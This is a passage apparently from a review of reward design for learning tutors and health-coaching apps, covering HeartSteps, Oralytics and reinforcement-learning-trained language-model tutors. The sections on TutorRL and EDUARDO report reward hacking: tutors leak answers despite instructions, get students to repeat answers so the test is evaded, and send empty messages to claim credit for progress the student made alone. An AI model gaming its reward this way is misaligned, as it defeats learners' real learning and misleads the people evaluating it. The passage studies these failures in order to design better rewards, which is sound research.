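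Dropout predictions also have to be extremely accurate. If the chance of leaving were the same after each of the 4,200 exercises, completion rates of 31.1% and 11.2% would mean that about 99.97% and 99.95% of students stayed after each exercise. The difference between a good and a bad policy is then only about 0.02 percentage points per exercise, so a small bias in the simulator could hide or reverse it.

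### Staying is not wellbeing

Zhai and colleagues describe their tutor's gradual approach as a balance between knowledge and the learner's wellbeing, but they did not measure wellbeing. Their data cover what learners said they remembered and whether they came back. MaiMemo counts someone as a dropout after 14 days without returning, whatever the reason.

People stay for reasons besides enjoying themselves or feeling well. The learners in these records were studying vocabulary for a graduate entrance exam, and someone terrified of failing it may practise every night. The Taipei students needed to complete their homework for the certificate. Leaving can also be good for a person who has learned enough, has found a better course or needs more sleep.

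In the formula, unhappiness affects the score only if it makes someone leave. Two policies with g = 1.5 and p = 0.9 both score 15, even if one makes learners anxious and the other doesn't. If the policy that causes anxiety taught slightly more, with g = 1.6, it would score 16 and the tutor would choose it. The danger is greatest where learners can't easily quit, as in a compulsory course, because their probability of staying remains high even when they are miserable.

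A tutor that could send reminders or threaten users with losing a streak might raise p without making anyone feel better, and it would earn more reward as long as some learning followed. Designers who want to protect wellbeing need to measure it separately, for example with a short questionnaire every few weeks, which they should also send to people who have stopped using the tutor.

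## Health coaches on the phone that count the cost of interrupting

A reminder that helps someone today can also make them more likely to ignore the next one. People who get too many may stop reading them or delete the app, and a coach rewarded only for what happens in the next half hour can't learn about these later effects. HeartSteps, which suggests short walks, and Oralytics, which prompts people to brush their teeth, both subtract an estimate of the later harm before deciding whether to interrupt. Neither app teaches a skill, but a tutor's hints and encouragement could become less effective in the same way.

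### HeartSteps: steps now against responses later

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe the second version of the app, built for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Participants wear a Fitbit step counter. Five times a day, at times they have chosen, the algorithm decides whether to suggest an activity that suits the moment, unless the sensors indicate that the person might be driving. The reward is:

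reward = log(steps in the next 30 minutes)

Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportional increase in steps. A rise from 163 to 295 steps earns more than a rise from 344 to 575, although the second adds almost 100 more steps. The algorithm therefore earns the most reward by getting people moving when they would otherwise have sat still.

To keep track of recent interruptions, the program calculates a "dosage" for each person:

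new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision

A suggestion's contribution to the dosage falls to 77% after a day and 17% after a week. If someone got a suggestion at every opportunity, their dosage would approach 20. Liao and colleagues chose the factor of 0.95 using data from the first HeartSteps trial, in which 37 sedentary adults received suggestions at random for 42 days. When the dosage was high, people appeared to respond less to the next suggestion and to walk less later.

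The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate the delayed effect, which is the reward it would lose later by sending a suggestion now:

delayed effect = γ × (future reward after sending nothing − future reward after sending a suggestion)

It calculates both future rewards with a simplified model in which a suggestion affects the future only by raising the dosage. The model leaves out other effects, such as one walk putting someone in the mood for another, but a fuller model would need more data than one person produces in three months.

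The algorithm is also unsure how much a suggestion helps right now. It works out the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds the delayed effect and sends a suggestion with that probability, a method called Thompson sampling. The probability of sending can't fall below 10% or rise above 80%. In this invented example, the estimated benefit is 0.3 on the log scale, with a standard deviation of 0.2:

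| Delayed effect | Chance that the benefit exceeds it | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.60 | 7% | 10% |

An algorithm based only on immediate effects would always use the first row. HeartSteps uses lower rows as the estimated delayed effect grows, even though the suggestion would help just as much over the next half hour.

The limits of 10% and 80% keep the algorithm learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), they also let researchers estimate the effects of suggestions afterwards and prepare the next version. But they cause extra interruptions for users. With 450 decisions over 90 days, someone who was always available would get at least 45 suggestions on average, even if none of them helped.

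The estimate also has a short time horizon. A discount factor of 0.9 earned the most reward in all three rounds of tuning on simulated users. With five decisions a day, a reward two days away then counts for 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward a week away for 2.5%. The estimate can therefore capture fatigue that sets in within days, but it gives almost no weight to someone giving up on the app a month later.

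### What happened to HeartSteps users

*Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024) reports that suggestions in the first trial increased steps over the next half hour on average, and that walking suggestions had a larger effect than prompts to stand up and stretch. But the effect shrank over the weeks.

Liao and colleagues compared the new algorithm with an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit in simulations based on the first trial. The new algorithm earned more reward for 29 of the 37 simulated participants. Its average advantage was 29.8 over 450 decisions, or roughly 7% more steps per half hour. The new algorithm was also better at handling errors in predicting people's usual steps, so some of this advantage may be unrelated to the delayed effect.

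The first eight real users took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision than in their first week, when the app sent no suggestions. Seven of the eight improved. The pilot had no control group, however, and people may walk more simply because they have joined a study. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, a trial of a different walking coach, analysed 7,711 people and shows how large this effect can be:

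| Change in daily steps from the month before | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | +390 | +289 |
| Randomly chosen messages | +467 | +353 |
| Messages chosen by reinforcement learning | +676 | +490 |

The learning coach did best, but the control group's increase was more than half as large as that of the coach's users. Its advantage over random messages fell from 209 steps a day in the first month to 137 in the second.

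The HeartSteps pilot also revealed two weaknesses in how the algorithm limited interruptions. One participant didn't respond to suggestions, and the estimated benefit fell below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 20% and 40%. Another responded strongly at first but became less responsive around 10 July, after many suggestions. The algorithm didn't begin to send fewer until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the estimate of the delayed effect needed to adjust faster.

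Steps in the next half hour are also only a proxy for a more active life. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) uses a closer measure, the average daily step count in the sixth week of the first trial, as a sign of lasting habits. According to *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025), the third version of HeartSteps followed people for 270 days instead of 90, which leaves more time for both habits and fatigue to develop.

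*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a trial that interrupts less often, for heart patients in rehabilitation. Patients have a fixed 50% chance of receiving an activity suggestion at each of two times a day. The researchers will use the data to give a learning algorithm better starting estimates in a later trial.

### Oralytics: a price in seconds of brushing

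Oralytics users have an electric toothbrush that records how long they brush and how hard they press. Twice a day, the app decides whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on their brushing or news that they have won a gift. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality in seconds:

quality = min(time spent brushing − time spent pressing too hard, 180)

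Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, and the cap of 180 keeps the algorithm from gaining anything by making people brush for too long.

Each participant would supply only 140 decisions, and brushing varies a lot from day to day. Trella and colleagues therefore chose a bandit, which needs less data than a method that predicts the future but ignores what a prompt does to later responses. They made up for this by subtracting a cost:

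reward = quality − cost of the prompt

The algorithm learns from this reward, but the designers judge its success by quality alone. The cost is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a prompt, the cost depends on averages over the past week, with recent days counting for more. With the weights that Trella and colleagues planned to use, it is:

| Share of recent opportunities with a prompt | Recent quality up to 111 seconds | Recent quality above 111 seconds |
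|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 50%, up to 80% | 0 | 100 |
| Above 80% | 100 | 200 |

The penalty for prompting starts sooner for people who already brush well, because the designers expected prompts to annoy them sooner. The 111-second value is the median brushing time in an earlier study, with sessions over 120 seconds counted as 120.

Quality and cost are both in seconds, so they can be compared directly. A prompt with a cost of 100 is worthwhile only if it adds more than 100 seconds of good brushing, which is most of a recommended session. A prompt with a cost of 200 is never worthwhile, because quality can't exceed 180. The cost therefore works almost like a constraint on the number of prompts.

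### A prompt that helps now and hurts later

Trella and colleagues modelled habituation, meaning that people gradually stop responding to a repeated message. In a simplified version of their model, a prompt initially adds 20 seconds to a session for someone whose recent quality is below 111 seconds. If the app sends prompts at more than 80% of the week's 14 opportunities, the effect halves for the following week. Otherwise it returns to 20 seconds. The table compares prompting every time with prompting half the time.

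| Week | Seconds gained per prompt, every time | Total gained, every time | Total gained, half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 280 | 140 |
| 2 | 10 | 420 | 280 |
| 3 | 5 | 490 | 420 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 525 | 560 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 559 | 1,400 |

Prompting every time works better over three weeks but much worse over ten. A bandit without the interruption penalty would still prompt every time, because even in week 10 a prompt gets a slightly higher immediate reward than no prompt. With the penalty, a prompt sent when the recent share of prompts is above the 80% limit gets a reward of 20 − 100 = −80, so the app waits until that share has fallen.

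Any penalty above 20 would have the same effect here, so where the limit is set matters more than the size of the penalty. With 11 prompts a week, just under 80%, the total would be 2,200 seconds. But if this person began to tire at 40%, the penalty would start far too late to prevent it.

### Tuning the cost on simulated users

To choose the weights, Trella and colleagues built simulated users from 13 people's brushing records. These people had never received prompts, so the designers had to assume how much prompts would help. They also assumed three levels of habituation, in which too many prompts reduced a user's response to 80%, 50% or 0% of its previous size. For each pair of weights, they simulated 100 trials with 72 users each.

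A penalty of zero gave the worst brushing in all three cases, both on average and for the bottom quarter of users. The best penalty was generally higher when habituation was stronger. For the bottom quarter, the extra penalty for good brushers worked best at zero, because these users hardly ever brushed well enough to incur it. The planned weights of 100 and 100 were a compromise between these results.

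In the simulation, however, some penalty for interrupting was bound to do better than none, because the simulated users lost interest at the same thresholds the reward used. The simulation could help the designers choose the size of the penalty, but it couldn't show whether real people tire at 50% or 80%, or whether they recover within a week.

### The Oralytics trials

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and followed 79 dental patients in Los Angeles for 70 days each. All of them received Oralytics (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024), so the trial had no comparison group to show how they would have brushed without it. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024; final version 2025), Trella, Zhang and colleagues leave the main analysis of brushing for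 later and ask whether the algorithm learned anything.

They used a test from *Did we personalize?* (2023), which developed it on HeartSteps data. For each of 16 situations, they ran the algorithm 500 times in a simulation where prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm had learned that a prompt was worth sending on evenings when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts weren't worth sending on mornings when someone had been brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

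The second finding is harder to interpret because the algorithm learned from quality minus cost. A prompt could look unhelpful because people didn't respond or because the designers had penalised it in similar situations.

The penalty for interrupting probably applied rarely. In about three quarters of decisions, the recent share of prompts was no higher than 45%, which carried no penalty if the thresholds stayed as planned. The penalty may have kept the number of prompts down, or the algorithm may have sent few prompts for other reasons. A comparison group with the penalty set to zero would have shown which explanation was right.

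The developers used an automatic alert as well as the reward to protect users. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the alert, which goes off if the algorithm chooses more than a set maximum number of prompts. It guards against software errors, which no penalty in the reward can prevent.

Timing was a more basic problem. The app scheduled prompts around the brushing times people gave at the start. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that in 47.6% of 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. A late prompt interrupts someone but cannot improve that session. If the reward still counted these sessions, the average benefit of a prompt would look about half as large as the benefit of one that arrived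 in time.

The second trial therefore adapts the timing, predicting from previous days when each person will brush. It no longer learns whether to send a prompt, and instead sends one with a fixed 50% probability at each of two times a day. Among the first 20 people to finish, the new prompt times fell within the three hours before brushing 58.8% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the times they had provided themselves. These figures don't yet show better brushing. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a control group without coaching, a planned enrolment of 230 and a completion date of September 2027.

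### Messages that help after a bad week

People can walk more and brush their teeth better without feeling happier. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether phone messages could improve mood. Medical interns are in their first year of training after medical school and have much higher rates of depression than the general population. Every week for six months, the researchers randomly assigned each of 1,565 interns to receive messages about mood, activity or sleep, or no messages. The interns rated their mood every day.

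This is a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person many times and so can show when a message helps. The effect of messages on a week's mood was 0.052 points lower for each additional point of mood the week before (p = 0.001). NeCamp and colleagues estimated that messages improved mood after a bad week and lowered it after a good one. Natural recovery can't explain this, because interns who received no messages after an equally bad week would recover too. Activity and sleep messages likewise worked best after weeks with few steps or little sleep.

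The effect would differ by only about 0.2 points between an intern whose mood averaged 4 in the previous week and one whose mood averaged 8, but that could still determine whether a coach helps. Suppose messages raised mood by 0.1 after bad weeks and lowered it by 0.1 after good ones, and half of all weeks were bad. Sending messages regardless of earlier mood would then have no effect on average, but a coach that took earlier mood into account could send them only after bad weeks.

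The coach would have to learn how its messages affect mood from many people at once. If other factors make weekly mood vary with a standard deviation of one point, detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes about 1,570 weeks with messages and as many without, and one intern provides only 26 weeks in six months.

Asking people about their mood is also an interruption. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) treats each measurement as an action that may do harm later, and tests this in simulations based on 42 HeartSteps participants. When measuring did no harm, measuring every time worked best. When it did some harm, sometimes never measuring worked best, and sometimes letting the algorithm learn when measuring was worthwhile did. A coach rewarded for mood also needs some ratings to learn from, but may annoy people by asking too often.

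### A reward for engagement, emotional fit and safety

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose a broader reward for programs that support people with conditions such as depression or addiction:

reward = w₁ × engagement + w₂ × emotional fit − w₃ × safety violation

Emotional fit is how well an action suits the user's emotional state, which the program would infer from text, tone of voice or the user's own reports. The last term is 1 if the action breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. Keerthana and Gupta don't give values for the weights, whose effects would depend on the scales of the three terms, as in SmartTutor. They suggest comparing policies on a Pareto front or having the program learn the weights.

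They also add a constraint on the expected total cost of emotionally or ethically unsuitable actions, so that high engagement can't make up for too many of them. But this constraint only limits the average, so if it allowed one violation per user, a policy could commit ten violations against one user and none against nine others. Preventing serious harms would need a rule that blocks the action every time.

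Keerthana and Gupta outline a simulation and several policies to compare, but they have not yet reported trial or simulation results for their proposal. They cite earlier work in which empathetic virtual coaches improved engagement and satisfaction, along with surveys that found limited evidence of long-term clinical benefits.

The proposed simulation would also be a weak test. Its engagement rate is the share of steps in which the program chooses to engage, so a program that always engaged would score 100% even if the user never replied. Under its measure of emotional fit, an action fits if it has the same sign, positive or negative, as the user's emotion. If the sign of an action reflects its tone, a gloomy reply to a sad person would count as a good fit and a cheerful one as a bad fit. The simulated users would tend to feel better whenever the program engaged "sensitively", because the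 designers would have written that rule.

The trial with medical interns supports the idea that a coach should take account of how someone has been feeling, but it doesn't show that the coach should be rewarded for emotional fit. Researchers could test that by giving two coaches the same information about users' moods and rewarding only one for emotional fit. A few months later, they could compare the two groups of users' wellbeing with a questionnaire that neither coach had been trained on.

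## Language-model tutors: rewarding the solved problem or the learner's later ability

A chatbot can explain almost anything in school mathematics, but it will also solve the exercise if the student asks. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how this affects learning in a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. (The journal PNAS published the final version in 2025.)

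The experiment covered about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 in autumn 2023. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which made up about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised on a set of problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

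Only the practice part differed between classes. One group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. These contained the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected, and told the model to give hints without giving away the answer. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

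| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Difference with GPT Base | +0.137 (48%) | −0.054 (−17%) |
| Difference with GPT Tutor | +0.361 (127%) | −0.004 (not significant) |

Both chatbots raised practice scores, and GPT Tutor more than doubled them. But GPT Tutor left students no better at solving problems alone, and GPT Base left them worse. A designer who looked only at practice scores would have judged both a great success. Asking students how well they had learned would also have misled the designer, as with Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

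GPT Base could have lowered exam scores by giving students wrong answers or by doing their work for them. Students most often asked it "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But the exam results suggest that doing the work for students was the main cause. Bastani and colleagues estimated how the effect on each exam problem varied with the chatbot's error rate on the matching practice problem. At average error rates, their estimates imply a loss of about 0.055, of which 0.035 would remain if the chatbot never made a mistake. The standard error of that remainder is 0.027, so the evidence that students were harmed by relying on the chatbot to do their work is suggestive but not firm.

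The exam also came straight after practice, so it measured what students could do alone that day, not what they remembered a month later. Because GPT Tutor had both the solutions and the instruction to withhold them, the experiment can't separate their effects. Newer work suggests something similar. FutureEd's *From the Field* counts a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, among growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. It adds that the paper doesn't settle how common or harmful this is.

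### A penalty for giving away the answer

Human tutors face the same choice between helping and holding back, which Koedinger and Aleven named the assistance dilemma in 2007. Students get stuck if they get too little help, but learn nothing if the tutor does the work for them. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) write in *The Assistance Dilemma* that language models lean heavily towards helping, because questions in their training text are mostly followed by answers and later training rewards replies that seem immediately helpful.

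Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used reinforcement learning to change this. Their method, TutorRL, trains a small language model by having it tutor another one:

1. The simulated student gets a maths problem that it solves between 1% and 60% of the time on its own.
2. Tutor and student exchange up to 16 messages.
3. The student attempts the same problem several times, with the whole conversation still in view. The share of correct attempts is the solve rate.
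4. A judge model, which is a language model that grades conversations, checks whether the tutor leaked the answer and whether it was helpful. It makes each check twice.

The tutor's reward is:

- solve rate, if the conversation passes every check
- solve rate − λ, if it fails any of them

Here λ is a fixed penalty. For each problem, the program runs eight conversations and makes the tutor more likely to give the replies from conversations whose reward was above the average of the eight. The researchers then tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems, using a different judge model to detect leaks.

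| Training | Rise in solve rate, percentage points | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer in nine conversations out of ten, despite instructions not to. Sometimes it was less direct and reduced the problem to a last step such as "2+3=?". Larger penalties generally reduced both leaks and solve rates, but the tutor with λ = 0.75 leaked less than those with penalties of 1 and 1.25. Differences between neighbouring rows may be mostly due to chance.

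With a penalty of λ = 0.5, leaking increases the tutor's average reward whenever it raises the solve rate by more than 50 percentage points. Above λ = 1, leaking should always lower the reward, because the solve rate can't rise by more than 100 points. Yet the tutor with λ = 1.25 still leaked in 15.1% of conversations. One possible reason is that the judge used in training missed some leaks. If it caught only 60% of them, a penalty of 1.5 would have the same average effect as a penalty of 0.9 applied to every leak. The judge used for testing may also have counted some messages as leaks that the training judge had accepted.

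Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching, but part of the 36.2-point rise at λ = 0 is copying, because the student can read the tutor's solution while taking the test. They also compared their tutor with LearnLM 2.0, Google's tutoring model, which leaked the solution in only 0.9% of conversations and raised the solve rate by just 4.3 points. They took this as a sign that LearnLM might give too little help, but the rise may have been small because the student had nothing to copy. They acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a delayed test on related problems.

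### EDUARDO: a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In October 2026, Macina and colleagues, some of whom had worked on TutorRL, published a method called EDUARDO that changes the test itself. It requires pairs of problems with the same method of solution. For example:

- If m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, find m² − 2m + 1.
- If r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, find r² − 5r + 10.

The short way to solve the first problem is to notice that m² − 2m must equal 7, which makes the answer 8. The same idea gives 4 + 10 = 14 for the second problem. A student who wrote down why m² − 2m equals 7 can reuse that reasoning on the second problem, but one who only copied down "8" can't use that answer there.

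Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second problem of each pair. It then had to solve its own problem from scratch, and the researchers kept the pair only if the two answers matched. They also rejected variants that the student found much easier or harder than the original. This left 8,671 pairs. A training conversation then works as follows:

1. The simulated student has already tried the second problem 16 times without help, which gives its starting solve rate.
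2. The tutor and the student discuss the first problem. The tutor doesn't receive the solution and has to work it out itself.
3. The program replaces every message from the tutor with "(hidden)".
4. The student, who can now see only its own messages, tries the second problem 16 times.

Because the tutor's words are hidden, anything useful has to be in the student's own writing. The reward starts from the normalized learning gain if the solve rate rises, and from the simple difference in solve rate (after − before) if it doesn't.

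The student in the example solved the second problem in 6 of 16 attempts before the conversation, or 0.375. If it solves 11 of 16 afterwards, or 0.6875, the gain is (0.6875 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. If it solves only 4 of 16, or 0.25, the gain is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. Losses use the simple difference so that small drops from a high starting score don't count too heavily.

A positive gain then shrinks if the tutor writes too much. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens (words or parts of words), and the tutor's private reasoning for each message has a budget of 512. If every message is twice its budget, the reward for the gain of 0.5 halves to 0.25.

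### Two gates

The conversation must also pass two checks, or gates, and a judge model votes three times on each. A conversation fails the first gate if the tutor gives away the solution, even in the form of a question. This includes stating the answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaving the student only the arithmetic. A conversation fails the second gate if the tutor makes a mathematical error or leaves one of the student's uncorrected. Failing either gate sets the reward to −0.2, regardless of how much the student improved.

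In TutorRL, at λ = 0.5, a conversation that leaked the answer and brought the solve rate to 1 earned 0.5, more than an honest one that reached 0.4. With Macina and colleagues' gates, any honest conversation with a positive gain earns more than one in which the judge detects a leak. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had tried a version of TutorRL that replaced the whole reward with a fixed penalty. Its tutor leaked in 5.3% of conversations but raised the solve rate by only 12.6 points. Macina and colleagues argue that their gates need no such balancing, because a leak no longer raises the gain much.

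The gates affect only training. They don't block a leaking message when the tutor is in use, so they are weaker than a filter that checks each reply before the student sees it.

During development, the tutor also found ways around the hidden-words test. One was to tell the student the answer and ask the student to repeat it, so that the answer still appeared in the student's message. Another was to send messages with no content and get credit for progress the student made alone. The second gate therefore also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should say or never engages with the problem.

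### Why telling still paid as well as teaching

Macina and colleagues checked whether the new test would stop the tutor from telling even without the gates. They trained four versions of a small tutor with 4 billion parameters, three of which each lacked one part of the method. The last column below shows how often a separate scoring model rated the tutor's reply above a human teacher's at the same point in a recorded lesson.

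| Version | Simulated gain | Handed over the solution | Preferred to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

Without the gates, the tutor handed over solutions about twice as often (95% confidence interval 57% to 65%, compared with 27% to 35% for the full method). The gains are too close to tell apart, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.20 to 0.27 without the gates and 0.21 to 0.29 for the full method. The 13% in the last row is misleading, because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty and an empty message can't give away a solution. Each version had only one training run, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

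Macina and colleagues conclude that the new test removes most of the benefit of telling the student the solution but doesn't penalize it, so training doesn't discourage it. Their student improves by about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. Even tutors that gave the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, so the student's own attempts account for much of the improvement.

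Unrestricted help lowered the exam scores of the students in Turkey by 17%. If the simulated student had reacted in the same way, rewarding the learning gain alone would have trained the tutor to hold back help. It would be useful to compare the two small tutors, one with gates and one without, in a trial with real students. If both groups did equally well on a later exam, handing over solutions would matter less than the judge's rules assume. If the students of the ungated tutor did worse, the simulation would be missing a harm to real learners.

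The measured rate at which a tutor leaks solutions also depends heavily on the judge. In the TutorRL study, the untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaked in 29.3% of conversations. In the EDUARDO study, the same model leaked in 93%, and a TutorRL tutor in 83%. The two studies ran their conversations differently, but EDUARDO's stricter test for leaks probably explains much of the gap. Schools should therefore not compare tutors using leak rates from different judges.

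The effect of training on leaks also varied across models. For a 14-billion-parameter model, training cut the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution from 98% to 32%. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the share was 9% before and after training, although the simulated gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

### What one problem at a time leaves out

The reward doesn't mention any teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's style show which techniques led to higher reward. Macina and colleagues used a judge model to classify the largest tutor's replies in 100 situations taken from real lessons, with another language model as the student.

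| Share of the tutor's moves | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify a step | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The first two declined because the gates penalize them. The tutor mostly replaced them with questions and requests for reasons, rather than analogies or hints. This makes sense under the reward, because when a student explains a step, the written reasoning remains visible in the test.

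A sixth move, setting the student independent work, fell to 0%. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage alone, but the benefit appears over several problems. In EDUARDO, the conversation covers one problem and the test follows immediately, so an exercise done alone takes up time without bringing any reward before the end. A short horizon also made helping look better than a challenge in the first section's invented example, though the horizon here is a whole conversation rather than a single exercise.

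A designer could extend the training to a series of problems and test the student only at the end. This would take a lot of computing time, since a run with single problems already takes 10 to 12 hours on eight powerful processors, and it would be harder to tell which of the tutor's messages had helped. It would also work only if the simulated student benefited from practising alone. EDUARDO's student is a fixed model, so only the text still in its context carries over from one problem to the next.

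Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, use a longer horizon of up to 100 turns. Their system divides a topic such as tariffs and sanctions into subtopics, and a learned policy decides which one to teach next while a language model conducts the conversation. The policy earns 10 on the turn when the student masters the whole topic and loses 0.1 on each of the other turns, so mastery after 40 turns earns about 6 in total and mastery after 90 turns about 1. This lets the tutor spend time on foundations that only help later. But the simulated student never forgets, so the reward gives no credit for review or for making knowledge last. The software around the tutor could also solve Macina and colleagues' problem more simply by setting unaided exercises on a fixed schedule, as Deep Thought did at the end of each level, so that the tutor wouldn't have to learn to set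 them.

The lack of encouragement has a different cause. The reward didn't penalize encouragement as long as the message stayed within its budget, but it didn't favor it either, so encouragement was almost as rare after training as before. SmartTutor had the opposite problem because its reward directly included the boost from encouragement. Neither reward gave the tutor an incentive to adapt its encouragement to what a student needed at that moment.

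Instructions might be enough to add missing behaviour to a strong model. When the prompt described the qualities the evaluators were looking for, Claude Opus 4.8's score for pressing students to reason carefully rose from 0.48 to 0.92, and the largest EDUARDO tutor's rose from 0.44 to 0.67. Macina and colleagues didn't test a prompt that asked specifically for encouragement or independent work, but it would be an easy first thing to try.

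### PEARL: emotional support as one score in eight

Another option is to put emotional support into the reward. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a maths tutor whose judge model scores each complete conversation on eight criteria:

- correct teaching
- not leaking the answer too early
- completing the lesson
- keeping explanations manageable
- asking guiding questions
- prompting the student to reflect
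- adapting to the student
- emotional support

For the last one, the judge checks whether the tutor uses an encouraging tone and treats mistakes as chances to learn. The tutor can't score well through kindness alone, because a conversation that ends before the lesson is complete scores zero on everything. PEARL also allows more help than EDUARDO, since a direct explanation doesn't count as a leak if the student has made a proper effort and is still stuck.

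The terms in SmartTutor's reward had very different effective weights. Chang and colleagues prevent this in their eight scores by comparing eight conversations about the same problem. For each criterion, they subtract the group's average from each conversation's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. They then average each conversation's eight normalized scores, so a criterion on which conversations differ a lot can't dominate the others.

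But this creates a new problem when conversations hardly differ on a criterion. Suppose seven of the eight score 0.9 for emotional support and one scores 0.7, while on leaks, four score 0.9 and four score 0.1. After the adjustment, the slightly less supportive conversation is about 3 points behind the others on support, but the leaking conversations are only 2 points behind on leaks. The reward would therefore penalize a small lapse in tone more than giving away the answer. Chang and colleagues round scores to five levels, which removes the smallest differences but wouldn't change this example. They could also weight the criteria unequally, but they would again have to decide how much each should count.

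To check the trained tutor, they had a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score it out of 100:

| Criterion | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Not leaking the answer | 41.1 | 76.5 |
| Prompting reflection | 37.0 | 82.6 |
| Average of all eight | 69.1 | 84.2 |

Emotional support barely changed because the original model already scored above 90. A tutor can sound supportive throughout without often stopping to praise the student, so this score is compatible with EDUARDO's 2% of affirmations. The two figures measure different things in different models, so comparing them can't show whether PEARL's tutor is kinder.

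The judge also rewarded longer conversations, which its designers hadn't wanted. When they first added reinforcement learning, the average conversation grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. More questions and more reflection raised the scores, and the simulated student accepted the extra rounds, though many children would have objected. A penalty for extra turns brought the average back down to 6.9 rounds without lowering the overall score.

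### Where the judge's scores come from

A judge model can reward qualities that no test can measure, within seconds of the conversation ending. PEARL's judge, however, learned to score from 803,000 examples that another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored and explained. The model that later evaluated the tutor was also from the Gemini family, so it and Gemini 3 Pro may favor the same kind of teaching.

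Chang and colleagues therefore also asked experienced teachers to compare 300 pairs of conversations. The judge's choice matched the teachers' 82% of the time, rising to 94% when one conversation was clearly better and falling to 69% when the two were close. Chance would give about 50%. The lower agreement on close pairs matters because training depends on comparing eight attempts by the same tutor, many of which will be close.

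In blind comparisons of complete conversations, teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model 66% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred it to GPT-5.1 only 43% of the time and to Gemini 3 Flash 41% of the time. The teachers' choices are better evidence than a related model's scores, but they don't measure learning, because the teachers were judging how the teaching looked in conversations with simulated students.

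The emotional support score is an even less direct measure of a learner's wellbeing. The judge assesses whether the tutor's text sounds supportive, so a cheerful sentence would get the same score whether a student found it comforting, patronising or irritating.

### Students who cannot leave

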